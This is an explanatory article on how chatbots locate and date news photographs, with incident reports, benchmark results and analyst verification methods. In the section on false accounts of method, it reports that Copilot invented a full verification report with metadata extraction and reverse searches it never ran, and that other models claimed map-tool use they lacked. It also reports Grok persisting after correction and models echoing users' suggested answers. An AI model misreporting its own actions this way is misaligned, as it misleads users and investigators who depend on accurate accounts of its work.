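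On 8 March 2026 a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. An account on X posted video of the fire, claiming it showed the aftermath of an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. According to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, a user asked Grok about the video, and it described a major fire in Tel Aviv that was consistent with missile debris. That answer only repeated the caption. Grok later said the video showed a residential fire in Tel Aviv in 2024, which fits the pattern of a resemblance error. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) matched the clip to a video from Vyro Media that the BBC had also used.

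Other systems gave much the same wrong date. In Full Fact's trial of several chatbots, ChatGPT attributed the video to the Israeli outlet N12, dated it 26 October 2024 and named a street. Gemini 2.5 Pro also answered October 2024. The systems probably found the same web page or post, since chatbots from different companies would be unlikely to give the same month just because the fires looked alike. Full Fact's prompts contained only links, so the models may not have seen the fire.

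In the Tow Center's test, o4-mini-high with Deep Research dated a photograph of a wrecked kitchen to the first weeks of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. Sergey Ponomarev had taken the picture for *The New York Times* in Azgour, Morocco, in a house wrecked by the earthquake of September 2023. Columbia Journalism Review compares it with an Associated Press photograph of a shelled kitchen in Kharkiv. The chatbot had searched by description, and both pictures would fit "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen". It may therefore have confused the two events because of the search results, without having memorized the Kharkiv picture.

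### A possible mechanism

One hypothesis is that a model gives too much weight to how often it has seen each event. Here is an example with invented numbers. A model has learned from 90 images that look like a new photograph, 60 from one older event and 30 from another. The true event happened after training, so it counts as the equivalent of one image, to allow for the possibility of something new. The clues in the photograph fit the true event five times as well as they fit either of the older ones. Multiplying the number of images by the fit gives each event's weight:

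| Event | Similar images | Fit with the clues | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older event A | 60 | 1 | 60 | 63% |
| Older event B | 30 | 1 | 30 | 32% |
| True event | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5% |

This is Bayes' rule with the image counts as the starting odds. The clues favour the true event 5 to 1, but its probability is still only about 5%. A model that has to name one event would usually choose A and sometimes B, much as Grok gave both Peshawar and Kabul for the same video. The clues would have to favour the true event 90 to 1 to raise its probability to 50%, and about 1,700 to 1 to raise it to 95%.

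A legible sign in the right language might be strong enough evidence to correct a wrong match, but not if the model dismisses it as fake. RTÉ describes how Grok identified a video of burning drainage canals beside a road in Tehran as the 2017 Skirball Fire in Los Angeles. Grok attributed the Persian signs to editing, and it kept to its answer even after users supplied footage of the 2017 fire and X's head of product told it to reconsider.

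The example starts from the wrong odds. The number of pictures the press published in earlier years is a poor guide to what someone posted this morning. A better starting point would be the share of such posts that are authentic. If half are authentic and the rest show one of the older events, the same 5-to-1 clues raise the probability of the true event to 83%. If only one in five is authentic, the probability is still 56%. People do recycle old pictures in wartime, so suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't justify a probability close to 5%.

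Outsiders can't count the similar images in Grok's or Gemini's training data, and a neural network doesn't keep a tally like the one in the table. The closest published support comes from another picture in the Tow Center's test, which showed Pope Leo XIV at the Vatican in May 2025, the month of his election. Most of the chatbots recognised the place but named an earlier pope, often Francis, and so got the date and the photographer wrong. Columbia Journalism Review suggests this may be because there are far more pictures of the earlier popes. This is only one picture, but it is a fairly clear example because the clothes and setting fit any recent pope, and the face is the main clue to which one it is.

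### Rival explanations

AI systems may take a wrong answer from the captions and replies around a picture, which seems to explain most of the ten cases of misplaced footage in Full Fact's trial. The wrong answer was usually a current news story, such as the unrest in Belfast. Systems named a specific older event in only three cases. One was the Glasgow fire. In the other two, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook a traffic jam in Armenia for the 2023 Burning Man festival, and a Gujarati community event in Blackburn for a viral parish council meeting from December 2020.

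However, Full Fact mostly investigates false claims, so a chatbot that repeats the captions it checks will usually be wrong. Grok contradicted accurate captions on the posts about Gaza and Minab, though replies in the threads could still have misled it. RTÉ cites the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat, which found that Grok's answer about Kabul seemed to reflect misinformation then circulating on X.

The wording of the question can also suggest an answer. When one user asked Grok "is this picture from 2014" about the girl begging for food, it answered yes. But *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) reports that a user asked only what year the pictures of Yazan Abu Ful were from, and Grok answered 2016. The language of the question can matter too. ASL19 describes an AI-generated video of falling missiles that Grok linked to Iranian strikes on Israel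 when users asked in English, and to Gaza when they asked in Arabic.

Search results may also cause these errors, though they sometimes help correct them. ASL19 counted how often Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh, its Persian-language fact-checking service. It found three mentions on 27 February 2026 and 214 on 1 March, and the total had reached 560 by 8 April. Some of these replies used Factnameh's work to identify footage of the Minab school correctly. The counts don't measure accuracy, but they show that Grok's replies depended partly on what it could find at the time. This could explain how the same chatbot gave Peshawar, Kabul and Minab as locations for one video without any change to the model.

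Adam Berry, a data scientist at the University of Technology Sydney, suspects that Grok's standing instructions caused the error. The instructions were to treat subjective viewpoints in the media as biased, which might lead Grok to discount a news agency's caption. That would not explain why Le Chat made the same mistake.

Pressure to answer probably makes all of these errors worse. RTÉ cites OpenAI research that found that training rewards models more for guessing than for admitting that they do not know. In the invented example, a model would have good reason to say that the picture could show any of several events. If it has to name one, it turns a 63% probability that the photograph is old into a flat statement that it is.

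These explanations could all be true at once. A rumour might suggest Kabul, the general similarity between two attacks on schools might make that location plausible, and a model that rarely declines to answer would then present it as fact. The published cases can't show how much each cause contributed, because nobody repeated the question with one of the causes removed.

### Famous landmarks and shared names

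Landmark bias is a similar but milder error in which a model gives one striking object too much weight and neglects the rest of the scene. In *HoloGeo*, for example, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a copy of the Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas and a statue of the Loch Ness Monster in Newport, in the United States, misled models about the location.

The paper measures the bias by giving a model three versions of each picture: the whole image, the image with the landmark masked, and the landmark alone. The answer for the landmark alone shows which place the landmark suggests, for example Paris. With P as the probability the model gives to a place, the two measures are

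bias intensity = ln P(Paris, whole) − ln P(Paris, masked)

bias harmfulness = ln [P(true place, masked) / P(Paris, masked)] − ln [P(true place, whole) / P(Paris, whole)]

In a hypothetical example, a model gives Paris 60% and Las Vegas 20% when it sees the whole picture, but 5% and 40% when the tower is hidden. Bias intensity is ln 12, or about 2.5, because the tower made Paris twelve times as probable. Bias harmfulness is ln 24, or about 3.2, because the tower shifted the odds between the two cities 24-fold toward Paris, the wrong answer. Bias intensity alone would not show harm, because it is also high when a landmark makes the correct answer much more probable.

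Zhou and colleagues used these measures to select 3,000 pictures for a benchmark, LandmarkBias-3K. They also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to use more of the scene, and called the result HoloGeo. The table includes GeoAgent, an existing specialised system, for comparison.

| | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.5% | 47.5% | 67.8% |
| HoloGeo | 27.3% | 47.1% | 68.2% |
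| GeoAgent | 23.6% | 45.3% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.5% | 35.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before the training | 16.8% | 28.7% | 44.6% |

The general models in the table are old, so their scores are weak evidence of how strong the bias is in current ones. The benchmark also contains only pictures on which a landmark had misled a larger Qwen model, so the low scores are partly a result of how the pictures were chosen. Yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B did even worse on YFCC4k, the set of ordinary Flickr photographs, where it placed only 11.5% within 25 km. A picture with a misleading landmark may still be easier to place than a picture of nothing in particular. The scores therefore don't show how much the landmarks reduce accuracy. Comparing accuracy on the same pictures with the landmark visible and hidden would show that. The table also appears to contain a mistake, since TransLocator, an older system,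 has the same three scores on LandmarkBias-3K as on YFCC4k.

The remedy was to train the model on about 30,000 examples in which larger models had examined several parts of a picture separately before combining the clues. After a short first stage of training on worked examples, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for three main things:

- naming the right country and city, with only a fifth of the credit for the country alone
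- marking the parts of the picture that contained useful clues
- giving reasons that another model judged to be accurate and consistent, and not based on a single clue when others were available

This training clearly made the model better at geolocation, but there is weaker evidence that it specifically reduced landmark bias. The share of answers within 25 km rose by 62% on LandmarkBias-3K, from 16.8% to 27.3%, and by 64% on the ordinary Flickr photographs, from 11.5% to 18.9%. If the main effect had been to reduce the bias, the gain should have been larger on LandmarkBias-3K, whose pictures were chosen to test for it.

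Zhou and colleagues also tested leaving out the reward for marking several parts of the picture. The share of photographs placed within 25 km of the true location fell from 47.3% to 43.0%, but the test set, IM2GPS, has only 237 photographs, so the drop amounts to ten of them. In the examples the paper shows, maps of which areas influenced the answer do suggest that HoloGeo uses more of the picture than the landmark.

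A name can mislead a model in the same way as a landmark. The Cape Town pub in Anthropic's geolocation test was called the Stags Head, and its more famous namesake in New Zealand led Sonnet 5 to answer Wellington. Opus 5's written reasoning became confused, and the model answered Melbourne, Australia.

Opus 5's answer shows that rejecting the famous match is not enough if the model has no better candidate. A business name is among the best clues in a photograph when only one business has it, but if several share it, the model has to use the rest of the picture to choose between them.

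### Measuring how often it happens

The incidents from Gaza, Minab and Glasgow show that resemblance errors occur, but not how often. The known cases would be consistent with an error rate of either 0.3% or 30% on new war photographs, because fact-checkers have little reason to write about a chatbot that answered correctly. On 28 February 2026, X users mentioned Grok 1.8 million times, compared with a daily average of 1.27 million, according to data that RTÉ exported from a monitoring tool. Many of those posts probably had nothing to do with photographs, and nobody has published the number that did.

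The mistakes that journalists have reported are poor evidence that Grok is worse than its rivals. Grok replies in public, where journalists can collect its mistakes, but usually only the person who asked sees an answer from ChatGPT or Gemini.

Researchers could estimate how often Grok makes resemblance errors from a large sample of its public replies. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) drew on more than 100,000 posts, according to Dirga. To use such a collection, researchers would have to pick out the questions about authentic pictures of new events, establish the true place and date of each picture, and count both the correct and the wrong answers.

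That would still not identify the cause. HoloGeo's masking test comes closer, because it changes one part of a picture and keeps the rest, but it concerns landmarks, not news events. A similar test for news photographs could work like this:

1. Collect authentic photographs of events from after the model's training ended. Unpublished frames from news agencies would be best, because no search could find a copy.
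2. For each one, name in advance the older event that a model is most likely to confuse it with, and count the pictures of that event in a large agency's archive.
3. Add equally difficult photographs of new events that have no well-known look-alike.
4. Ask about each picture several times in separate conversations, without a caption or tools, and let the model answer that it can't tell.
5. Repeat the questions with a true caption, a false caption, a leading question and web search, changing one thing at a time.
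6. Sort the answers into correct, the look-alike named in advance, other errors, and no answer.

The second step is the most important because, once a tester has seen a wrong answer, they can find some resemblance between almost any two disasters. A wrong answer therefore counts as a resemblance error only if the tester predicted it.

If the hypothesis about image counts is right, models should choose the predicted event even without captions or search, and more often when the archive holds more pictures of it. If the errors appear only with a false caption or with search, the caption or search results are a better explanation. Measuring an error rate of 20% to within five percentage points would take about 250 photographs with a look-alike. Showing that the error rate is 20% with a look-alike and 10% without one would take about 200 photographs in each group.

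The tester could later repeat the test on a version of the model whose training data includes the new events. If the hypothesis is right, many of the errors should disappear. The model could then make new errors, such as attributing later photographs of graves elsewhere to Minab.

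## How far to trust stated confidence and reasons

A model that mistakes a girl in Gaza for a girl in Yemen would do less harm if it added that it was only 30% sure. That number is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that how sure it says it is matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers at "90% sure", about 90 are right.

Suppose a model locates 200 photographs. It is "90% sure" of 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and "60% sure" of the other 100, of which 55 are right. The gap is 30 points in one group and 5 in the other, so the average gap is 17.5 points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error (ECE). For n answers sorted by stated confidence into groups B₁, B₂ and so on,

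ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in a group. Papers usually write it as a fraction, here 0.175.

The ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A low ECE also doesn't show that the confidence is useful. The model in the example got 115 of its 200 answers right. If it had assigned 57.5% confidence to every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have used that number to decide which answers to check. Its actual confidence is not much more useful for this, because keeping only the answers at 90% raises accuracy from 57.5% to 60% and discards half of the answers.

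### Sure of what?

"90% sure" means little unless the reader knows how far off an answer can be and still count as right. In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview placed half of the photographs within 37 km of their true location and 23.7% within 1 km. If it had said "50% sure" every time, its stated confidence would have been about right for a radius of 37 km but more than double the true rate for 1 km.

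People who are good at locating photographs give a separate confidence for each level of location, such as country or region. In an example from GeoRC, Talreja and colleagues' collection of expert explanations, a GeoGuessr player is 100% sure that a scene is in Argentina but calls the Córdoba mountains only "likely".

GeoGuessBench's *AI Geolocation Benchmark*, a small project with no named author, asked 15 models for coordinates, a country and a confidence from 0 to 100 on up to 100 Street View locations. It reports that the models averaged 84% confidence and were accurate 87% of the time, but does not define "accurate". This can't mean naming the right country, because the models averaged only about 80% on that. The models were therefore slightly underconfident by the benchmark's undefined measure of accuracy, but slightly overconfident if judged on naming the country.

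The differences between models are larger. OpenAI's o3 had an average confidence of 69 and named the right country 93% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average of 74 and was right 53% of the time. Confidence scores from different models are therefore not comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro got one country in ten wrong, but its average confidence rounds to 100, so its scores are little help in spotting those mistakes.

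Confidence in a date also has to be judged against a margin of error. Suppose a model dates 100 photographs, each with a stated confidence of 90%. If it gives the exact year for 55 of them and comes within three years for 85, it is overconfident by 35 percentage points for the exact year but by only 5 for a margin of three years.

### Calibration on place and time

TimeSpot, the benchmark for dating and placing photographs, includes one of the few published sets of calibration figures for both tasks. Wasi and colleagues give the ECE of four models:

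| | Continent | Country | Season | Phase of daylight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.021 | 0.054 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.042 | 0.085 | 0.063 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.076 | 0.125 | 0.089 | 0.072 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.110 | 0.095 |

The paper concludes that calibration gets worse as questions get more specific, and that all models are overconfident, especially about time. The table supports only part of this. Every model has its highest calibration error on the country, not on either question about time. The table has no figures for the month or the hour, which models find hardest. Expected calibration error (ECE) also can't show overconfidence, because it measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not which of the two is higher.

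These scores are also probably not what a user would see. GPT-4o mini got the phase of daylight right for only 31.55% of the photographs. With an ECE of 0.051, its average confidence can't have been more than about 37%, much lower than the assured tone of a typical chatbot answer would suggest. The printed prompt doesn't request a confidence figure, and it instructs the model to answer every question "regardless of certainty". The scores may be probabilities that the researchers took from the model's output. If so, the small calibration errors in the table are little evidence of how far to trust a model that writes "I am 95% sure".

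In a September 2026 study, *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang showed five models a street photograph and the name of a place, and asked whether the camera had been within 150 m of it. The models answered yes or no and gave a confidence from 0 to 1. When the correct answer was no, the place was between 150 m and 6 km away.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of false acceptances with confidence of 0.8 or more |
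|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 97.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 100.0% |

Across all five models, 83.8% of false acceptances came with a confidence of at least 0.8. Opus 5 was the exception at 9.8%, though this figure is less certain because it answered only about a third as many questions as the others. A user could filter out most of Opus 5's false acceptances by ignoring its low-confidence acceptances. However, its caution also led it to reject more than half of the true claims.

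To separate skill from a general tendency to say yes, Zhang and Wang used a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The discrimination score is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims a model accepts, F is the share of false claims it accepts, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A model that can't tell true claims from false ones scores 0, and 1 is a common minimum for useful discrimination. When the false place was 150 to 300 m away, Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best score, 0.68, and Opus 5 scored 0.32. A confident yes from any of these models is therefore poor evidence that the photograph shows the named street rather than the next one.

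Specialised systems can also give wrong answers with high confidence. *GeoSEAN* (2026), which sorts street scenes by country within South-East Asia, gave most of its correct answers a confidence above 0.9. But some of its wrong answers also scored near or above 0.9, because the countries have similar vegetation, vehicles and roadside shops.

Training can make the average gap much smaller. On thirteen general visual benchmarks, *VL-Calibration* (2026) reduced the ECE of Qwen3-VL models from 0.421 to 0.098. But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested the same method and found that the models' confidence still did not follow their written reasoning. The link was weakest for what the models reported seeing. A model might learn that it is right about 70% of the time on a type of question and say "70%" each time. That would improve the ECE but would not flag an answer in which it had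 misread a sign. Neither study was about geolocation, so the size of these effects on photographs of places is unknown.

### Declining to answer

Some photographs, such as a close-up of a white wall, contain no clue to where they were taken. Others support only a coarse answer. *Around the World in 80 Timesteps* (2024) gives the example of a close-up of a kangaroo, which suggests Australia but not where in Australia. Its system assigns a probability to every location on Earth instead of choosing one point. The picture is easy to locate if the probability is concentrated around one town, but if it is spread across a continent, an exact answer would be a guess.

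A system can use such an estimate to decide when to abstain. In *Leveraging Selective Prediction for Reliable Image Geolocation* (2021), the user sets a distance scale and a confidence threshold, and the system answers only if its confidence at that scale meets the threshold. For the kangaroo photo, it would answer at the scale of a country but not a city. This is more useful than a flat refusal because the user still learns the likely country.

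Researchers disagree about what makes a photograph locatable. *LocationAgent* kept a picture only if a human annotator located it. An older score, L_visual, uses the contents of the picture. Software labels each region, for example as sky, road or sign, then adds up the areas, giving more weight to the labels that help most with location. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models*, adjust this score by how well an existing reasoning model does on the picture:

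L = L_visual · [(1 − α) + α · L_reason]

L_reason is close to 1 if the reasoning model's guess is near the true location. It falls as the error grows, and falls further if a system that looks up similar pictures does better. The setting α controls how much L_reason affects the score. For example, with invented values of 0.8 for L_visual, 0.25 for L_reason and 0.5 for α, the score drops from 0.8 to 0.5.

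Computing this score requires the true location, so nobody can use it directly on a new photograph. Yu and colleagues use it to prepare training data. Their model learns from this data to recognise pictures that need longer reasoning, but it doesn't learn to refuse. Removing the reward for choosing the right depth of reasoning lowered the share of Flickr photographs placed within 750 km only slightly, from 77.9% to 76.7%.

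General models that decide for themselves when to abstain often do so in the wrong cases. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested this with questions about the positions of objects, some of which could not be answered from the picture. No model scored above 55% on both precision (the share of its abstentions that were on unanswerable questions) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained). The task differs from geolocation, but the result gives investigators reason not to assume that a model which sometimes says "I can't tell" will do so for the right photographs.

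The instructions also have a large effect on how often models name a building. When Zhang and Wang let models leave the building blank, the models did so in 43.6% of answers. When the answer format did not allow "unknown", the figure fell to 1.6%. The change in format gave the models no new information about the buildings, so many of the additional names must have been guesses.

In the same study, the user's message sometimes mentioned a place near the photograph's location but not the exact spot. At sites where models usually failed without such a hint, their answers tended to be as far from the camera as the hint was, at least for hints up to 3 km away. Many answers repeated the place the user had named. When a model's answer matches a location the user suggested, it may therefore reflect nothing in the photograph.

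What a refusal saves depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that a right answer saves an investigator g hours and a wrong one wastes c hours. Acting on an answer with probability p of being right is worthwhile only if p · g is greater than (1 − p) · c, which means

p > c / (g + c)

If a right answer saves one hour and a wrong one wastes three, the investigator should act only on answers that are more than 75% likely to be right. The "90% sure" answers from the opening example would pass if the confidence were accurate, and 100 of them would save 60 hours overall. But only 60 of the 100 are right, so acting on them wastes 60 hours overall, and refusing them all would be better. If a wrong answer wasted only half an hour, the same answers would save 40 hours, and refusing them would be a mistake.

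In the Tow Center's test of news photographs, chatbots declined to answer or expressed uncertainty less often with Deep Research, a longer research mode, turned on, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Such modes did not necessarily produce more correct answers, so a longer search can remove a useful warning without improving the answer. The chatbots' tone was not a reliable guide to accuracy either, because they were sometimes confident when wrong and hesitant when right.

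### Comparing models' reasons with experts'

A written explanation seems to be a better test than a confidence score, since a reader can compare it with the picture. GeoRC measures how good these explanations are. Three expert players wrote its 800 reasoning chains, which cover 500 Street View scenes. All three explained the same 150 scenes, and they divided the other 350 among themselves. A good chain moves from a large area to a small one and mentions only features that distinguish one place from another.

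To score a model's chain, Talreja and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as a judge:

1. The judge compares each step in the model's chain with the whole expert chain and gives it up to 100 points for similarity. The average is the precision.
2. It then compares each step in the expert's chain with the whole of the model's chain. The average is the recall.
3. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

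| Source of the chain | F1 score | Right country |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, compared with one another | 56.69 | 90.0% to 97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.74 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.42 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 42.31 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.19 | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.09 | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 24.00 | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.41 | 64.4% |
| A language model told the place but not shown the image | 18.13 | – |
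| An expert's chain for a different scene | 1.90 | – |

The leading models come close to the experts on place but are about 13 points behind on reasons. The comparison on place is approximate because the experts' percentages appear to come from the 150 shared scenes and the models' from all 500. The experts also sometimes used a compass that the models did not have.

Of the four leading models in the table, GPT-4.1 scored highest for its reasons but was the least accurate at naming the country. A persuasive explanation is therefore weak evidence that the location is right.

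The F1 score measures agreement with an expert, not whether the stated reasons are true. Experts scored only 56.69 against one another, because two people can recognise Norway from different clues. The judge isn't given the photograph, so it can't check whether a feature is really there. Talreja and colleagues also tried a judge that was given the photograph, but its scores correlated less well with human grading (0.50 instead of 0.69).

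In the baseline without the image, a language model is given only the country and city. It can still list poles, plants and road markings typical of that place, and some of these plausible inventions will match the expert's list. Small open models scored only slightly higher than this baseline, and the paper infers that they get very little information from the image.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the small models, because the baseline always uses the right place. Qwen3-VL-8B named the wrong country for 35.6% of the scenes, and an explanation based on the wrong country will usually score badly. If those explanations scored as low as explanations for a random scene, the rest would average about 34, well above the baseline. Their real average is probably lower, since neighbouring countries share many features. Even so, a reader who relies on a small model's reasons will often get a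 generic description of a country.

### Invented evidence

Talreja and colleagues found explanations in which models described writing or infrastructure that wasn't in the photo, or misidentified plants. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described faint Cyrillic letters on a bus stop and took them for the start of "Zolotonosha", a city in Ukraine. The scene was in Ukraine, but the letters did not exist.

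James Hays thinks models recognise a place before they look for reasons, partly because of cases in which a model guesses correctly but cites a feature that isn't in the photograph. In an interview with Georgia Tech, he asked why the invented feature so often fits the correct guess. If the false clue had led the model to its answer, the answer should usually have been wrong. The argument is reasonable, but other clues in the same chain of reasoning may still have contributed.

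Some clues were real but did not support the conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed another scene in Germany because of a white roadside post with an orange reflector, but the road was in Czechia. Llama 3.2 cited a blue sky with white clouds as evidence that a photo was taken in Victoria, Australia, although such a sky could be almost anywhere.

The models also missed small details that the experts used, such as yellow and black stripes at the end of a bridge in Panama, or the dashes at the edge of a Norwegian road, which are longer than those in Sweden. This is possibly because the software shrinks the image before the model processes it.

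A list of visual evidence doesn't show that a model used that evidence or that its answer is more accurate, even when the model writes the list first. Zhang and Wang made three models fill in a checklist, adapted from GeoRC, before naming a location. It covered infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, writing and terrain, and the models had to write "not visible" for any missing category. The models complied, but the share of answers within 1 km did not change at the harder sites and rose by only 1.04 percentage points at the easier ones, an increase that could be due to chance.

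### False accounts of method

Models also describe work they have not done. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced one of the imaginary Google Maps searches in GeoRC, writing that it had confirmed the exact location in Ukraine. A Qwen3 model, also without tools, wrote that it had examined Google Earth. It placed its Australian scene in New Zealand's Canterbury region, near Featherston, which is on a different island from Canterbury.

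The most elaborate case comes from the Tow Center's test. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Copilot, asked about a photograph of the earthquake in Myanmar, produced a complete verification report. It claimed to have:

- extracted metadata from the file
- run the picture through Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex
- used Bellingcat's ShadowFinder
- searched the records of the US Copyright Office

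The report concluded that someone named John Smith took the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025. The uploaded file was a screenshot without metadata, so at least one of the report's steps was impossible. Each false step made the report look more like an investigator's work, and a reader who judged it by thoroughness would have trusted it more than an honest "I don't know".

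Newer chatbots have the same problem in a milder form. In its November 2026 test, The Paper (澎湃新闻) found that models claimed to have used map tools they could not fully access. ChatGPT later said it had not really matched the terrain in Google Earth's 3D view. Gemini listed many limits on its tools, including an inability to move freely around a 3D globe.

An admission like ChatGPT's is also the model's own account of its method, so it is not much more reliable than the original claim. A question that suggests the model skipped a step may be enough to produce an admission. The record of tool calls, if the product shows one, is much better evidence of what the model did. A link to the page or map view is also useful, because a reader can open it.

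### A clue to check

Even a reason that had no influence on a model's answer can help an investigator. Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, told Columbia Journalism Review that the reasoning is often "just a first draft", and that its value lies in giving someone a place or clue to verify. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test read out-of-focus writing in a photograph of a protest in Los Angeles, which helped them find the exact location. An investigator can compare that writing with the real signs there, even if the model had already recognised the street.

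To be useful, a clue must be in the photograph and must also be more likely to appear in the proposed place than in the alternatives. The Tow Center also used a photograph of the October 2024 floods in Valencia, Spain. Perplexity started from a car's number plate, the stone trim on the buildings and the muddy brown water, and got the place, date and photographer right. Grok's Deep Research mode picked up many of the same clues but answered Venice, Italy, because it gave too much weight to a shirt with the words "Venice Beach", which people wear all over the world.

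A model can cite a false clue and still name the right location. Someone who enlarged the photo of the Ukrainian bus stop and found no lettering would have reason to discard that clue, but not to rule out Ukraine.

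## Checking a model's answer with an analyst's methods

Open-source investigators were testing suspected locations long before a chatbot could suggest one. OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol* describes the work as a cycle, because a new finding often sends people back to an earlier step. Taken together, the published guides give roughly this order:

1. Save the file as found, and work on a copy.
2. Look for earlier copies.
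3. Read the metadata.
4. Separate the features that stay in place from those that can move.
5. List rival candidates for the location.
6. Match several independent features to satellite or street-level images.
7. Work out where the camera stood.
8. Date the photograph.

The Valencia flood photograph from the Tow Center's test is a good one for trying an analyst's methods, because Perplexity placed it correctly and Grok did not. Alberto Saiz took it for the Associated Press on 30 October 2024. It shows people walking through a flooded street with piled-up cars.

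### The file, its copies and its metadata

When a web page may become evidence in court, OHCHR's minimum is to save its address, its source code and a dated capture of the whole page. OHCHR also recommends recording a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the investigator collected it, but it can't reveal earlier editing. The investigator leaves the collected file unaltered and does any cropping or brightening on a copy.

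A model can't help with this step, and uploading a picture to one can do harm. OHCHR warns that relying on outside companies may be a problem for people who need to keep an investigation confidential, for example when they have a witness's unpublished photograph. Uploading the Valencia picture carries no such risk because newspapers had already printed it.

The second step catches Grok's mistake. When Columbia Journalism Review ran the photograph through Google's reverse image search, it found exact copies in news articles, many with a clear credit to Saiz. The agency's caption names Valencia and gives the date. Anyone who ran that search would have known that Venice was wrong without considering the shirt. Investigators should run the search themselves and open the pages, because a chatbot may report a search it never made.

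Even a successful search may miss an earlier copy that someone deleted or sent by private message, so OHCHR prefers the phrase "first copy found online" to "first copy online". The number of copies also means little, because if fifty newspapers print the Associated Press caption, the investigator still has only one source for what it says.

For most published news pictures, an analyst could reasonably stop here. But a bystander's photograph from this morning has no earlier copy to find, so the rest of this example covers the case where the search found nothing.

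The analyst next checks the metadata. News agencies usually write the caption and the photographer's name into the file, but a copy from a website may have lost them. Platforms also convert pictures when people upload them, and OHCHR points out that the remaining metadata may then describe the converted file instead of the original. In either case, the analyst can ask the photographer or the agency for the original.

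A model that can run code can read these fields and compare them with the scene. In a test that Willison describes in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, Sam Patterson gave OpenAI's o3 photographs with false GPS coordinates and prompted it to read them. The model detected that coordinates in suburban Bangkok did not fit a scene from the coffee-growing Andes. This mismatch was easy to spot, but coordinates moved only two streets away would still have fit the scenery. Removing the metadata from the copy given to the model is safer, because the model's answer can then serve as a separate check on the coordinates.

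### Fixed and movable features

A feature can tie a photograph to a place only if it stays there. Sorting the clues that the two chatbots used in the Valencia picture shows how little some of them were worth:

| Clue | Can it move? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Venice Beach" on a shirt | Yes, with the wearer | Almost nothing |
| Number plate | Yes, with the car | Where the car is registered |
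| Muddy brown water | Yes, it drains away | A recent flood |
| Stucco walls with stone or brick trim | No | Southern Europe |

The number plate is a better clue than the shirt because most cars stay in the country that registered them, while people everywhere buy clothes with foreign place names on them. But Perplexity's description of the plate doesn't identify Spain, because a white background, black characters and part of a blue European Union band would also fit an Italian car. The order of the characters would distinguish the two, since current Spanish plates have four digits and then three letters, whereas Italian ones have two letters, three digits and two more letters. A street full of Spanish plates would be strong evidence, whereas a single one could be on a tourist's car.

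Models are useful at this step because they can pick out many details at once. Foeke Postma of Bellingcat told Columbia Journalism Review that they sometimes point out features he might not recognise immediately, and that their reading of some landscapes had pleasantly surprised him. When they go wrong, they misjudge how much a clue matters, as Grok did, or cite one that isn't in the picture. An analyst can check for both errors by enlarging the picture, finding each clue, and asking whether it would still be there if every person and vehicle left.

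Radu Casapu, the GeoGuessr champion, told Georgia Tech that he also starts with fixed features, such as roads and electricity poles, because they often look the same throughout a country.

### Rival candidates

According to Columbia Journalism Review, Grok considered both Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy, and chose Italy because the other clues looked European. But both candidates came from the same shirt, so if the shirt was irrelevant, Grok had no useful alternative.

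A better list would start from different clues. The flood and the style of the buildings suggest eastern Spain, but also Emilia-Romagna in northern Italy, which had severe floods in 2023 and 2024. The investigator would then look for something that differs between the two, such as number plates. Venice is a weaker candidate because the streets of its historic centre have no cars, and its usual floods come from high tides in the lagoon, which don't leave cars in a heap. The mainland part of the city does have ordinary roads, so the cars alone don't exclude it.

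A model saves the most work at this step because it can suggest places the investigator has never heard of. It may also favour famous places over obscure ones that fit equally well. A map search can help correct for this. Bellingcat (2023) introduced a tool that searches OpenStreetMap, a map maintained by volunteers, for objects and structures the user has identified in a picture. The search can return a village as easily as a capital, provided that someone has mapped the objects. Before the tool existed, Bellingcat's starting points had included the colour of soil in Google Earth, minarets and plants.

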